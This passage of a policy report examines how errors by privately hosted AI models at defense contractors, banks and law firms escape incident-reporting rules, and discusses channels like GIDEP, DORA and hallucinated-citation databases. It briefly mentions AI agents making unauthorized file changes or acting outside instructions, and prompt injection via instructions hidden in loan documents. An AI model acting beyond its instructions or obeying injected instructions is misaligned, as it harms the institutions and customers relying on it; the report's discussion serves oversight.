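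Other AI failures fit the definition better. If the model's software sends parts of a manual to its maker as telemetry, and the maker has no right to receive them, the contractor has disclosed protected information. An AI agent's unauthorized changes to files could also count, because the clause's definition of "compromise" includes unintentional changes that violate a system's security policy. In both cases the contractor would have to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting, which would give investigators far more evidence than a 30-day chat log.

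Under the eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, cleared defense contractors must immediately report a cyber incident on a classified network. The report must describe the technique used, include a sample of any malicious software the contractor has isolated, and summarize what information the incident may have exposed. These items don't cover an AI error such as a wrong torque value, which involves no attack technique, malicious software or exposed information.

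Contractors must also report any loss or compromise of classified information, which can include leaks caused by an AI error. If a model copies a secret paragraph into a summary and staff send it over an unclassified network, the contractor must report the leak even though no one intended it. The final report must give the full name and social security number of the person primarily responsible, along with any disciplinary action. That person would probably be the employee who trusted the summary. No required item covers the software, so the security agency could receive ten such reports about the same model and attribute each leak to an employee's carelessness.

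### The safety notice

DFARS's *Notification of Potential Safety Issues* (2023) comes closest to covering the torque error. The clause applies to defects in equipment that a contractor supplies to the government or services for it, if the defect could kill, permanently disable or hospitalize someone, destroy a weapon system, or cause more than $1 million in property damage. Purchasing rules still require the clause in contracts for repair, maintenance and overhaul, according to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*.

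Overtightened landing-gear bolts could plausibly meet that threshold. Once the contractor has credible information about them, it has 72 hours to notify the contracting officers, the officials who award and manage the contract. Within five working days it must send a written summary of the defect, a chronology, a list of items that may be affected and the name of a contact. The notice does not count as an admission of responsibility, which should make contractors somewhat more willing to send one.

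That list does not require the contractor to name the model. The contractor could do so under "any other relevant information", and a careful investigator would, because finding every affected aircraft means finding everyone who received the wrong answer. But if the contractor attributes the error to the mechanic, the notice will describe bolts and a training problem and leave out the model.

The clause also leaves out errors that someone catches in time. If the mechanic checks the manual and uses 45, the aircraft has no defect, so the contractor has nothing to report. If an inspector finds the problem with the bolts before the aircraft leaves the workshop, the contractor will probably treat the repair as ordinary rework. These near misses may be the largest group of cases, like those the pharmacists catch in the hospital example.

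The clause applies less clearly when the contractor supplies the tool and Air Force mechanics use it, because the contractor has not serviced the aircraft. One could argue that the AI tool is a "system" the government acquired, with a deficiency that could hurt someone, but the clause does not define "system" and seems written for physical equipment.

The number of safety notices is hard to establish. A Federal Register notice (2026) estimates that contractors submit about 253,000 responses a year under the department's quality-assurance rules, but that total combines several kinds of submission.

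### The shared database for defective parts

Defense contractors can learn about one another's faulty parts through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a database in which companies and agencies report defective and counterfeit items. A proposal in the Federal Register (2014) would have required reports on common items whose defects had reached more than one customer. The proposal led to *Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2024), a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchases across the government. The clause gives contractors 60 days to report and requires them to check GIDEP for other companies' reports as part of their quality control. Isolated AI sites have no such duty to read published warnings.

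A downloaded model would rarely qualify for GIDEP. The clause covers items that a contractor purchases for delivery to the government or on its behalf, and the aircraft contractor downloaded its model for free and kept it. If the contractor had bought the tool from a software company and delivered it to the Air Force, the clause might have covered it. However, under a separate FAR provision, contracting officers cannot put the clause in contracts for commercial products and services, and many AI tools are commercial products.

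The exception for defects that reached a single customer is also hard to apply to retrained models. A contractor does not have to report a defective item if it can confirm that the organization where the defect arose released the item to only one customer, unless the item is counterfeit. Suppose an agency receives its own retrained version of an open model. If the retraining caused the torque error, only that agency has the defect. If the error was already in the original weights, every organization that downloaded them may have it. The contractor would have to test both versions to find out, and it has little reason to do so when blaming the retraining spares it a report.

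### Why two contractors may never learn that they share a fault

If a second contractor that maintains Army helicopters uses the same model and gets the same kind of error, its safety notice goes to different contracting officers. When the department wrote the safety rule, some commenters wanted the notices to go through GIDEP, but the department answered that its aim was to alert the affected contracting offices quickly, according to the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Notification Requirements for Critical Safety Items* (2007). That approach makes sense for a cracked part on one type of aircraft but works badly for a model that many unrelated programs use.

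Classification makes it harder to pass the information on. A report that includes classified details is itself classified, so the contractor can send it only over approved systems to people with the right clearance. Recipients must also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the information. The helicopter team will struggle to show that it needs a report on transport aircraft before it knows that the two share a fault. Some programs are closed even to most people with top-secret clearances, and the existence of a few is itself secret.

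The contractors may also be competitors, in which case neither would be eager to tell the other that its own mechanics had followed bad advice, even if both programs were unclassified.

The effect on detection is large. Suppose the 200 sites in the earlier example belong to 40 defense programs, with five sites each. The defect causes 20 harms a month across all the sites, but one every two months in each program. If one harm in ten is serious enough for a safety notice, a program's contracting officers receive a notice about every 20 months. An office that read the notices from all 40 programs would receive two a month.

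A model's fault is often not secret. For example, reporting that "this version swaps digits when it reads scanned tables" reveals nothing about an aircraft. But someone with the authority to release that sentence has to separate it from the secret details around it, and no rule described here assigns anyone to do this for model errors.

### Which government offices can see across programs

The National Security Agency (NSA) comes closest to having a view across programs. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes its director the National Manager for national security systems, which are government systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. The NSA assesses the security of these systems across the government and shares information about threats and vulnerabilities. In an emergency, its director can order an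 agency to act, including on a system that another organization runs for it.

NSPM-12 also orders new incident reporting standards to create "government-wide awareness". The NSA's director had 60 days from June 12 to recommend them. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets policy for these systems, then had 60 days to adopt them, and agencies had another 60 to change their procedures. If every step took the full time, the last deadline would be around December 9, 2026, so some agencies may still be making the changes.

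These standards might cover the torque error, depending on the threshold for reporting, but NSPM-12 is a cybersecurity policy that deals mainly with attacks. Agencies must also give the NSA an inventory, but the memorandum requires only a count of their systems, not a list of the AI models inside them. If the NSA learned of a fault in one version of Nemotron, it could not use that count to find the other programs that run it.

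Some contractors' tools would fall outside the standards. Systems that are critical to military missions count as national security systems, but the legal definition excludes routine business applications such as logistics. A maintenance assistant on a classified network would still count because the network handles classified information, but it might not count on a contractor's unclassified network, especially if the contractor runs it for its own purposes.

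NSPM-11 is more relevant because it concerns AI directly. It gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems that includes reporting requirements. That policy does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires agencies to track ordinary model errors. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to include technical malfunctions and unintentional drops in performance, but the term appears nowhere else in it, so the definition creates no duty by itself. NSPM-11 also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on the subject and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

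In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* advised organizations to notify the government when advanced AI agents take significant actions outside their instructions. The advice is voluntary, and it would not cover an AI system that gives a wrong torque value.

### Secrecy and the channels for sharing faults

There are good reasons to keep a model's weaknesses secret. An adversary who knows that a military model misreads certain tables could plant such tables in documents the model is likely to process. Air-gapped sites can take months to install a fix, so the adversary could keep exploiting the weakness long after someone reported it. Even a bare count of incidents might reveal which programs depend on AI.

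This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because an adversary can download the same weights and look for faults directly. The more valuable secret is which programs use which model. The argument is much stronger for a version retrained on classified data, since an adversary could not otherwise test it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks that the Pentagon itself recognizes. A department memo describes outdated classification procedures as "endangering" to its mission (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The volume of classified material is still growing, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Officials who struggle to manage existing documents are unlikely to prioritize releasing a note about a misread table.

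Contractors can report incidents without making them public, because the government already has restricted channels. The cyber incident clause lets the department share what it learns from contractors' reports with other defense companies in its information-sharing program, while limiting details that identify the source. Under another DFARS provision, reporting a cyber incident is not, by itself, evidence of poor security. For national security systems, NSPM-12 calls for a shared online workspace at the unclassified, secret and top-secret levels, open to everyone who owns or operates such a system.

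GIDEP is the best-documented precedent for sharing reports of faults that no attacker caused. Competing companies have to use it to warn one another about bad parts, although it is unclassified and its reports must leave out trade secrets and anything the law forbids contractors to disclose. There seems to be no public example of anyone using GIDEP or a classified channel to report that a model gave wrong answers.

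NSPM-11 may have created a better way to send such warnings. It directed defense and intelligence officials to start exchanges by early October for agencies to share AI models and data across separate secure networks. An exchange that records who takes each model could warn every agency that has it, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do without a list of users. Contractors that download their models from a public website would not be in the exchange's records.

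## How banks run private models and report failures to supervisors

Banks probably check their models more thoroughly than hospitals, defense contractors or law firms do. A large bank keeps a list of its models, has them tested by people who did not build them, and continues to measure their performance in use. The results go to the bank's managers and to its supervisor, the public authority that inspects it. If the results show a fault, other banks using the same model will usually not hear about it.

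### Where bank AI runs

True air gaps seem rare in banking because most of a bank's models use data from outside the bank. A model that scores loan applications from a website needs a connection to that website, and a fraud model needs card payment data as the payments happen. A bank could air-gap a model that only summarizes internal audit files, but no bank appears to have announced doing so.

Some banks run AI models on systems that the models' developers cannot access. In June 2025, BNP Paribas announced an internal platform that runs open models and models from the French developer Mistral in the bank's own data centers. On December 1, 2025, HSBC announced that it would host Mistral's commercial models itself. This keeps prompts from Mistral, but it is unclear whether HSBC or a cloud company owns the machines. JPMorgan Chase instead introduced LLM Suite in 2024, a portal that gives staff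 access to models from outside developers such as OpenAI under the bank's own controls.

No supervisor appears to have published figures on how much bank AI runs on banks' own machines, in private cloud tenancies or on hosted services. The closest evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that the survey found 86% of firms use AI. The figure was 75% in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside companies supply 53% of the systems that matter most to firms.

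A supplier's model can run on the bank's own servers, as at BNP Paribas, and a model the bank built can run in a rented cloud, so the 53% doesn't measure the share of systems that send data out of the bank. A better hint is that three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report on the survey. This figure counts relationships, not models, and only about 100 firms completed the whole survey. Still, it suggests that British financial firms commonly rent computing, so many "private" bank models are probably isolated at most from the developer, not from the cloud company.

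### How a bank checks a model

Model risk is the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. The three federal bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued the current US guidance on it, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on April 17, 2026. It replaced guidance from 2011.

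A bank that uses a statistical model to decide on personal loans enters it in an inventory, with enough information to understand its risks. The bank then rates the model's importance based on its use and the size of the portfolio that depends on it. A model used to decide on a billion dollars of lending gets much closer scrutiny than one used to forecast branch visits.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. Reviewers, who have enough independence and standing to object, examine the model's design and data, and the bank may test it on loans from a period that the developers did not use. Once the model is running, staff compare its predictions with what happened. If it predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank may recalibrate it, rebuild it or adjust its output.

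This comparison covers only approved loans, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A wrong refusal therefore leaves almost no trace in the bank's records, unlike a wrong approval, which eventually shows up as a loss. To find wrong refusals, a bank can have loan officers review a sample of refusals, watch for jumps in the refusal rate, or buy credit-bureau data on how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders.

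The guidance also calls for banks to validate models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code or the data. But only 24% of the firms in the 2026 British survey said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can test it as much as it likes, but it usually can't examine the training data either.

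### Generative AI falls outside the US guidance

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI (which includes language models) and agentic AI (systems that take actions) from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical credit model, but not a language model that reads an applicant's payslips and passes an income figure to the credit model, although an error in either can lead the bank to refuse the same loan. The agencies add that a bank should use its ordinary risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need.

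The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The bulletin promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but the agencies do not appear to have issued one. Such a request would impose no new rules, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes.

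The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, and lists sixteen areas that examiners may look at, from data governance to testing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no requirements for banks. The framework suggests that monitoring may cover infrequent events that could do serious harm, and that internal reports may include incidents and payments to compensate customers. Both suggestions would help with rare defects. A bank that followed them would have much of the information an outside investigator needs, but the reports would go to its own managers.

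Britain's 2023 model risk principles are broader. They apply regardless of the technology and include factors relevant to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

### Four hundred wrong refusals

Suppose a bank receives 20,000 loan applications a month and normally refuses 30% of them. A new version of its credit model treats some weekly wages as monthly and wrongly refuses 400 applicants in its first month. Every system stays online, nobody has broken in, and the applicants' data are correct.

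Refusals rise from about 6,000 to 6,400, or from 30% to 32%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a rise, since the standard deviation is about 65 refusals. But the mix of applicants changes from month to month, so a manager could easily blame the economy or an advertising campaign.

When bank staff find a fault in a private model, they have to work out whether to report it. The main EU rule is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. The main US rule is the computer-security incident notification rule, which the three federal banking agencies have enforced since May 2022.

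| | DORA (EU) | Computer-security incident rule (US) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services | An event that actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information |
| When the bank must report | The incident affects critical services and either involves malicious access that may cause data loss or meets two of six thresholds | The incident materially disrupts, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, service to a material portion of customers, a major business line, or operations important to US financial stability |
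| First deadline | 4 hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and normally 24 hours after it becomes aware | 36 hours after the bank determines that the incident qualifies |
| Later reports | 72 hours after the first notice; a final report within a month after that | None under this rule |
| The 400 refusals | Probably not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |

The six DORA thresholds are surprisingly low. An incident meets one if it:

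- affects more than 10% of the clients using a service or more than 100,000 clients, with similar limits for transactions and business partners;
- attracts media coverage or repeated complaints, or threatens the loss of clients or a breach of regulation;
- lasts more than 24 hours, or takes a critical service down for more than two;
- affects two or more EU countries;
- damages data badly enough to obstruct the bank's business or its legal duties;
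- costs more than €100,000, including lost revenue and compensation.

The 400 refusals would easily meet the thresholds for duration and cost. The fault lasted a month, and if the bank lost €300 in revenue on each loan, the total would be €120,000. But the thresholds apply only if the fault counts as an incident, and a model that misjudges correct data on a working system has probably not compromised the system's security. If a software update had instead caused the same refusals by overwriting the income field in the bank's database, it would have compromised the integrity of the data, and the bank would probably have to report it.

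The US rule excludes this case for two reasons. No system or data was harmed in the ordinary sense, and the 400 people affected are too few, at 2% of the month's applicants and a far smaller share of the bank's customers. So the rule would probably exclude the case even if a database had been corrupted. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) describes the rule as covering serious breaches, and banks are likely to read it that way.

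Both rules suit their purpose of warning supervisors about attacks and outages before they spread. Other laws may cover the refusals. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, either automatically or on request, and the EU's AI Act could require a report if the refusals breached a protected group's fundamental rights. But each applicant sees only their own refusal and cannot know about the other 399.

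### What banks tell one another

Banks already warn one another about attacks through FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a nonprofit that the industry set up in 1999. Members share information such as the addresses of computers used in an attack, samples of malicious software, descriptions of new scams and weaknesses in common software. They can do this without being identified to other members. Each item is labeled to show how widely recipients may share it.

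FS-ISAC has also published guidance on how criminals use AI, how they might attack a bank's models and how to assess AI vendors. It does not appear to collect ordinary model errors. Members would have good reason to share an attack in which a criminal hid instructions in a loan document to make a language model approve the loan, but the system has no obvious place for errors that involve no attacker, such as the same model misreading a weekly wage.

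Banks also have less incentive to report wrong loan refusals than to report attacks. A bank that reports an attack is a victim warning other likely victims, but one that reports 400 wrong refusals admits its own mistake, and the people it refused might sue. Competing lenders must also be careful about discussing how they decide on loans, because competition authorities could see it as collusion. A short note like the one suggested for hospitals could avoid most of these problems if it left out the bank's lending criteria, but someone would have to set up a channel for it.

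Supervisors send confidential advisories about incidents, often with details removed, to senior risk and security officers, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025). These advisories rarely become public.

### A proposed database of financial AI incidents

Gupta and colleagues propose a global, semi-public database that only regulators could add to. They searched regulators' websites for incidents since 2010 and found 20 trading errors that they attribute to AI-driven systems. None of the 20 was in any of four public AI incident databases. They say this is because financial firms report such errors to regulators in confidence.

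Each entry would have 15 mandatory fields, including the type of asset, the region, the kind of trading system, the share of trades that AI made, and whether a human was supervising. To hide firms' identities, the entries would give percentages instead of amounts and leave out all dates and times. Regulators would report only AI-driven trades that moved a price by more than 5% or pushed trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average.

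Regulators are a good source of incident entries because they already receive reports that the public never sees and can check an entry before adding it. Building on existing trade reports would also limit the extra work.

The test of the database is much weaker. Twenty cases were too few to analyze, so the researchers used software to generate 2,999 artificial incidents modeled on them. Artificial records can show that the format works, but they can't reveal patterns in real markets that the original 20 did not contain. The researchers found no significant difference between regions and concluded that risks are spread evenly, but they could have missed a real difference, and the generating software may have determined the result. Their statistical model explained only 3% of the variation (an R² of 0.03). They also report 92% precision in detecting emerging risks, but they had no real incidents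 to check this against, so it is weak evidence of how the database would perform in a crisis.

Leaving out the dates causes a more basic problem, because an analyst can't tell whether several firms' systems failed together without knowing when each one failed. Gupta and colleagues want the database to give early warning of crashes, which is hard with undated entries. They acknowledge that the omission limits one standard test of whether one event helps predict another. One compromise would be to give supervisors the exact times and the public only the quarter in which each failure happened.

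The database would also miss the faults most relevant to isolated models. It covers trading, so it would exclude 400 wrong refusals, which move no market price. Like the European Commission's reporting template, it has no field to identify the model inside a system. Adding a model fingerprint, visible only to regulators, would identify the model without exposing a trading strategy.

### Many banks relying on one model

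Supervisors worry about shared models mainly because of trading. In Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warns that growing reliance on AI models could lead traders to behave like a herd and disrupt markets. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) adds that Barr is concerned about traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data. People still make most decisions. In the British survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year.

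Shared credit models could do harm sooner and less visibly. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three use the same model with the same data and cutoff, the chance is one in 20. Real lenders fall somewhere in between because they add their own data and rules. But when lenders share an error, they refuse the same people, so applying to another one doesn't help.

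Errors in a shared model also add up unnoticed across banks, as in the earlier example of 200 sites. If 25 banks ran the faulty credit model and each refused loans to 400 people as a result, 10,000 people would be affected, and probably none of the banks would have to report it.

One strong reply is that supervisors already see what is happening across banks, while no authority can do this as well for hospitals' local models. US examiners now ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a common set of questions and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor Breeden rejected a parliamentary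 committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

An examiner who finds the weekly-wage fault at one bank could in principle check for it at the next. But routine examinations can be a year or more apart, and US supervision is divided among three federal agencies and the states. Examiners must keep what they learn at one bank confidential, so they can warn the others only in general terms. They also depend on banks' knowledge of their own systems, which was often limited in the British survey.

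Supervisors can tell more easily when banks share a supplier than when they share an error. Under DORA, financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to the authorities. European authorities used these registers to name 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. If one of them had an outage, supervisors could quickly work out which banks it affected.

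A bank that downloads an open-weight model for free has no contract with the developer, so the model may not appear in the register. It should appear in the bank's own model inventory, if the bank includes generative AI there. Supervisors could ask banks to add the model's fingerprint and original developer to that inventory, then compare inventories across banks. They would then know which banks to call about a fault, though one bank would still have to report it first.

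## How law firms keep AI private and where its errors surface

Bank supervisors can ask how a bank's models are performing, but lawyers' regulators discipline lawyers and do not inspect their software. The public therefore usually learns of an AI error in legal work only when it reaches a court filing and someone there notices it.

### Confidentiality and client instructions

US lawyers must keep confidential everything they learn in representing a client, whatever its source. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, applied this duty to language models in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Before entering client information into a tool, a lawyer has to find out who could see it. If the tool learns from what users type, the lawyer also needs the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

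Running the model on the firm's own machines solves only part of this problem. In the same opinion, the ABA warns that a self-learning tool could reveal one client's information when the firm uses it for another client. A downloaded model does not learn from prompts by itself, but the same risk arises if the firm trains it on old files or lets it search every client's documents at once.

Large corporate clients often give their law firms written guidelines that may ban some AI tools or require permission for each one. A firm with fifty such clients may find it easiest to apply the strictest terms to all of them.

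### Privilege and hosted tools

Attorney-client privilege lets clients refuse to reveal what they and their lawyers said in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", material prepared for a lawsuit. A client who shares privileged text with an outsider can lose the privilege, so courts have had to decide whether an AI company is an outsider.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a New York federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's chats with the public version of Claude. Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used it to draft about 31 documents on his defense, without any instruction from his lawyers. Rakoff gave three reasons: Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner was not using it to obtain legal advice, and the chats were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company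 to train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner also lost privilege over anything his lawyers had told him once he typed it into Claude.

The confidentiality point would not apply to a model on a firm's own server, because no outside company receives the text. Rakoff also suggested that a tool used at a lawyer's direction might count as the lawyer's agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists non-public tools and lawyers' own use of AI among the questions the ruling left open.

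Other judges have been more lenient. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* describes a Michigan case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer did not have to hand over her AI materials. National Law Review's *A Third Court Addresses AI Privilege and Protective Order Issues* (2026) reports that a Colorado court also held that using a consumer chatbot does not automatically forfeit work-product protection, though the plaintiff had to name the tool. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call Rakoff's ruling flawed and fear that it will deter people from using AI to get legal help. Their concern is reasonable for people who cannot afford a lawyer, but a firm can't count on getting a more lenient judge.

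In the UK, the Upper Tribunal held in 2026 that putting confidential documents into an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. The tribunal's term is misleading because, as Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* (2026) points out, ChatGPT is a proprietary hosted service. The judge meant tools like ChatGPT, which are nearly the opposite of an open-weight model on a firm's own server.

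The same judge regarded Microsoft Copilot, which also runs in the cloud, as safe for tasks such as summarizing, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) distinguishes consumer tools from business tools used under lawyers' direction. The privilege rulings therefore give firms reason to avoid consumer chatbots, but a private cloud tenancy will often be enough.

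Court orders can set stricter rules for using AI on the other side's documents. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes a Kansas order that allowed only closed tools for material exchanged in the case. In another Kansas case, Airbnb had given confidential files to Alan Tillman, a defendant without a lawyer. Tillman kept them on his own hard drive but let OpenAI's Codex program read them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the judge ruled that this counted as submitting the files to an AI tool. The court's order had required Tillman to certify beforehand that he could delete the material from the tool, a promise that a firm can make if it runs the whole model itself. Tillman said he could erase his own copies but could not vouch for the provider's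 backups.

Deleting all AI records carries its own risks. The day after the Tillman ruling, the US Justice Department told prosecutors in a memo to consider whether a company under investigation can reconstruct what its AI did. Robinson's *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026) notes that the memo singles out zero data retention as an arrangement companies may have to justify. A local system lets a firm keep its own logs without giving a provider a copy.

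### Where firms run their models

Most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, according to an industry survey that Hicks (2026) cites in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. These tools could be consumer chatbots, or models running in a private cloud tenancy or on the firm's own servers.

Firms' own announcements are a little more specific. In 2023, Dentons, one of the world's largest law firms, introduced fleetAI, a chatbot that used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Dentons said that nobody outside the firm could see the data and that the system erased it after 30 days. This is a private cloud tenancy, which lets a firm advertise its privacy without owning a server. Renting therefore looks more common than owning, but this evidence is too thin to estimate how many firms do either.

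### What a firm has to report

No legal regulator appears to require firms to report an AI error as such. State bars and courts discipline lawyers for how they used the AI's output. Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer must report a colleague whose misconduct raises a substantial question about honesty or fitness to practice, and an honest mistake with a research tool would rarely qualify. The EU's AI Act treats some AI tools for judges as high-risk, but not the research tools law firms use.

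Britain comes closer, since lawyers who put client documents into a public chatbot must report themselves to their regulator. In the Upper Tribunal's judicial review cases, lawyers must also sign a statement that every precedent they cite exists, can be found and supports their argument. Anyone who signs it when a citation is false should normally expect to be referred to their regulator. But both rules concern the lawyer's conduct, so a regulator could handle ten referrals without learning that the same model had invented the cases in all of them.

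### One invented precedent

Suppose a firm's local model writes a memo on whether a client can end a supply contract over late deliveries, and one of the five precedents it cites does not exist.

At best, an associate looks up all five, can't find one and deletes it. This takes a few minutes, though on an air-gapped network the associate has to carry the list to a connected computer. The firm probably won't record the near miss.

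An invented case is also the easiest kind of legal error to catch. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which lawyers admitted that AI had put false quotations into their brief. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Someone has to read the cases to find that kind of error. Connecting the model to a legal database reduces errors but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in research tools that look up real sources, though newer products may do better.

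If nobody catches the invented case, the client may end the contract and face a lawsuit from the supplier. The ABA's Formal Opinion 481, from 2018, requires a lawyer to tell a current client about a material error, meaning one that is reasonably likely to harm the client or that would make a reasonable client consider leaving. The firm must therefore admit that the advice was wrong, but the opinion predates chatbots and doesn't require the firm to name the software. The client has no duty to tell anyone else about the error.

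The firm will probably notify its malpractice insurer too. These policies generally cover claims made during the policy year, and many let a firm report a mistake before the client complains, so that a later claim is still covered. This gives firms a financial reason to report early. The insurer will ask how much the mistake could cost, but it can estimate that without knowing which model made the mistake.

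The invented case may also end up in a brief, where the opposing lawyers and the judge will look for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them when challenged. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in 2023. Penalties can now be harsher. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes how a federal judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

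### The database of invented citations

Decisions like these are the only place outsiders can compare AI errors across many law firms. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has collected them since April 2025. He had 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details.

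Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions. This rule keeps out weak cases, but it also excludes false citations that a lawyer quietly withdrew or that the judge chose not to mention.

The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI. Part of it may disappear as more cases are added, because some decisions take months to find. The database grew by 879 entries between May 17 and November 23, but going by the quarterly figures, only about 700 of its decisions seem to date from that period. The other 175 or so would be older decisions found late, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise.

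Hicks notes that most entries involve people representing themselves, not law firms. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of the first 100 entries involve people without lawyers, 18% involve lawyers or their staff, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Some entries are only suspected AI errors. Vaquill AI (2026) counted 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 listed in October, a share that is high partly because US court records are easier to search.

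Charlotin concludes, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That seems fair for court filings, but filings are unusual because an opponent is paid to find mistakes in them. Nobody has that job when a model drafts a contract. A badly worded clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute years later, when the model may no longer be in use. In due diligence, where lawyers check a company's contracts before a client buys it, a model might miss one clause among 3,000 documents, and the buyer may not find out until after the sale, if at all.

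The database is weaker still as evidence about isolated AI. It has a column for the tool, but many entries read only "Implied" or "Unidentified", because a judge can punish a false citation without establishing which program wrote it. AI's role can be uncertain even in a prominent case. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent. Two judges called the explanation unsatisfactory, but the post cites the newspaper, not the court, for the detail that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search.

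Suppose the 200 sites in the earlier example are law firms, and a defect in their shared model causes 20 harmful errors a month in total. If one in 20 of those errors led to a court decision, which is a guess, the defect would add one entry a month to the database, among about 125 others. The entry might name the firm, the judge and the fine, but not the model.

### Insurers and bar associations as collectors

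Someone could pool reports from law firms before they reach a court. The likeliest collectors already receive some of the information.

| Possible collector | What it already receives | Can it penalize the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice insurer | Claims and early notices of possible claims | Yes, by raising premiums or refusing to renew |
| State bar or other regulator | Complaints and reports of misconduct | Yes, up to ending a lawyer's career |
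| Voluntary bar association | Members' questions; in the ABA's case, pooled claims data from insurers | No |

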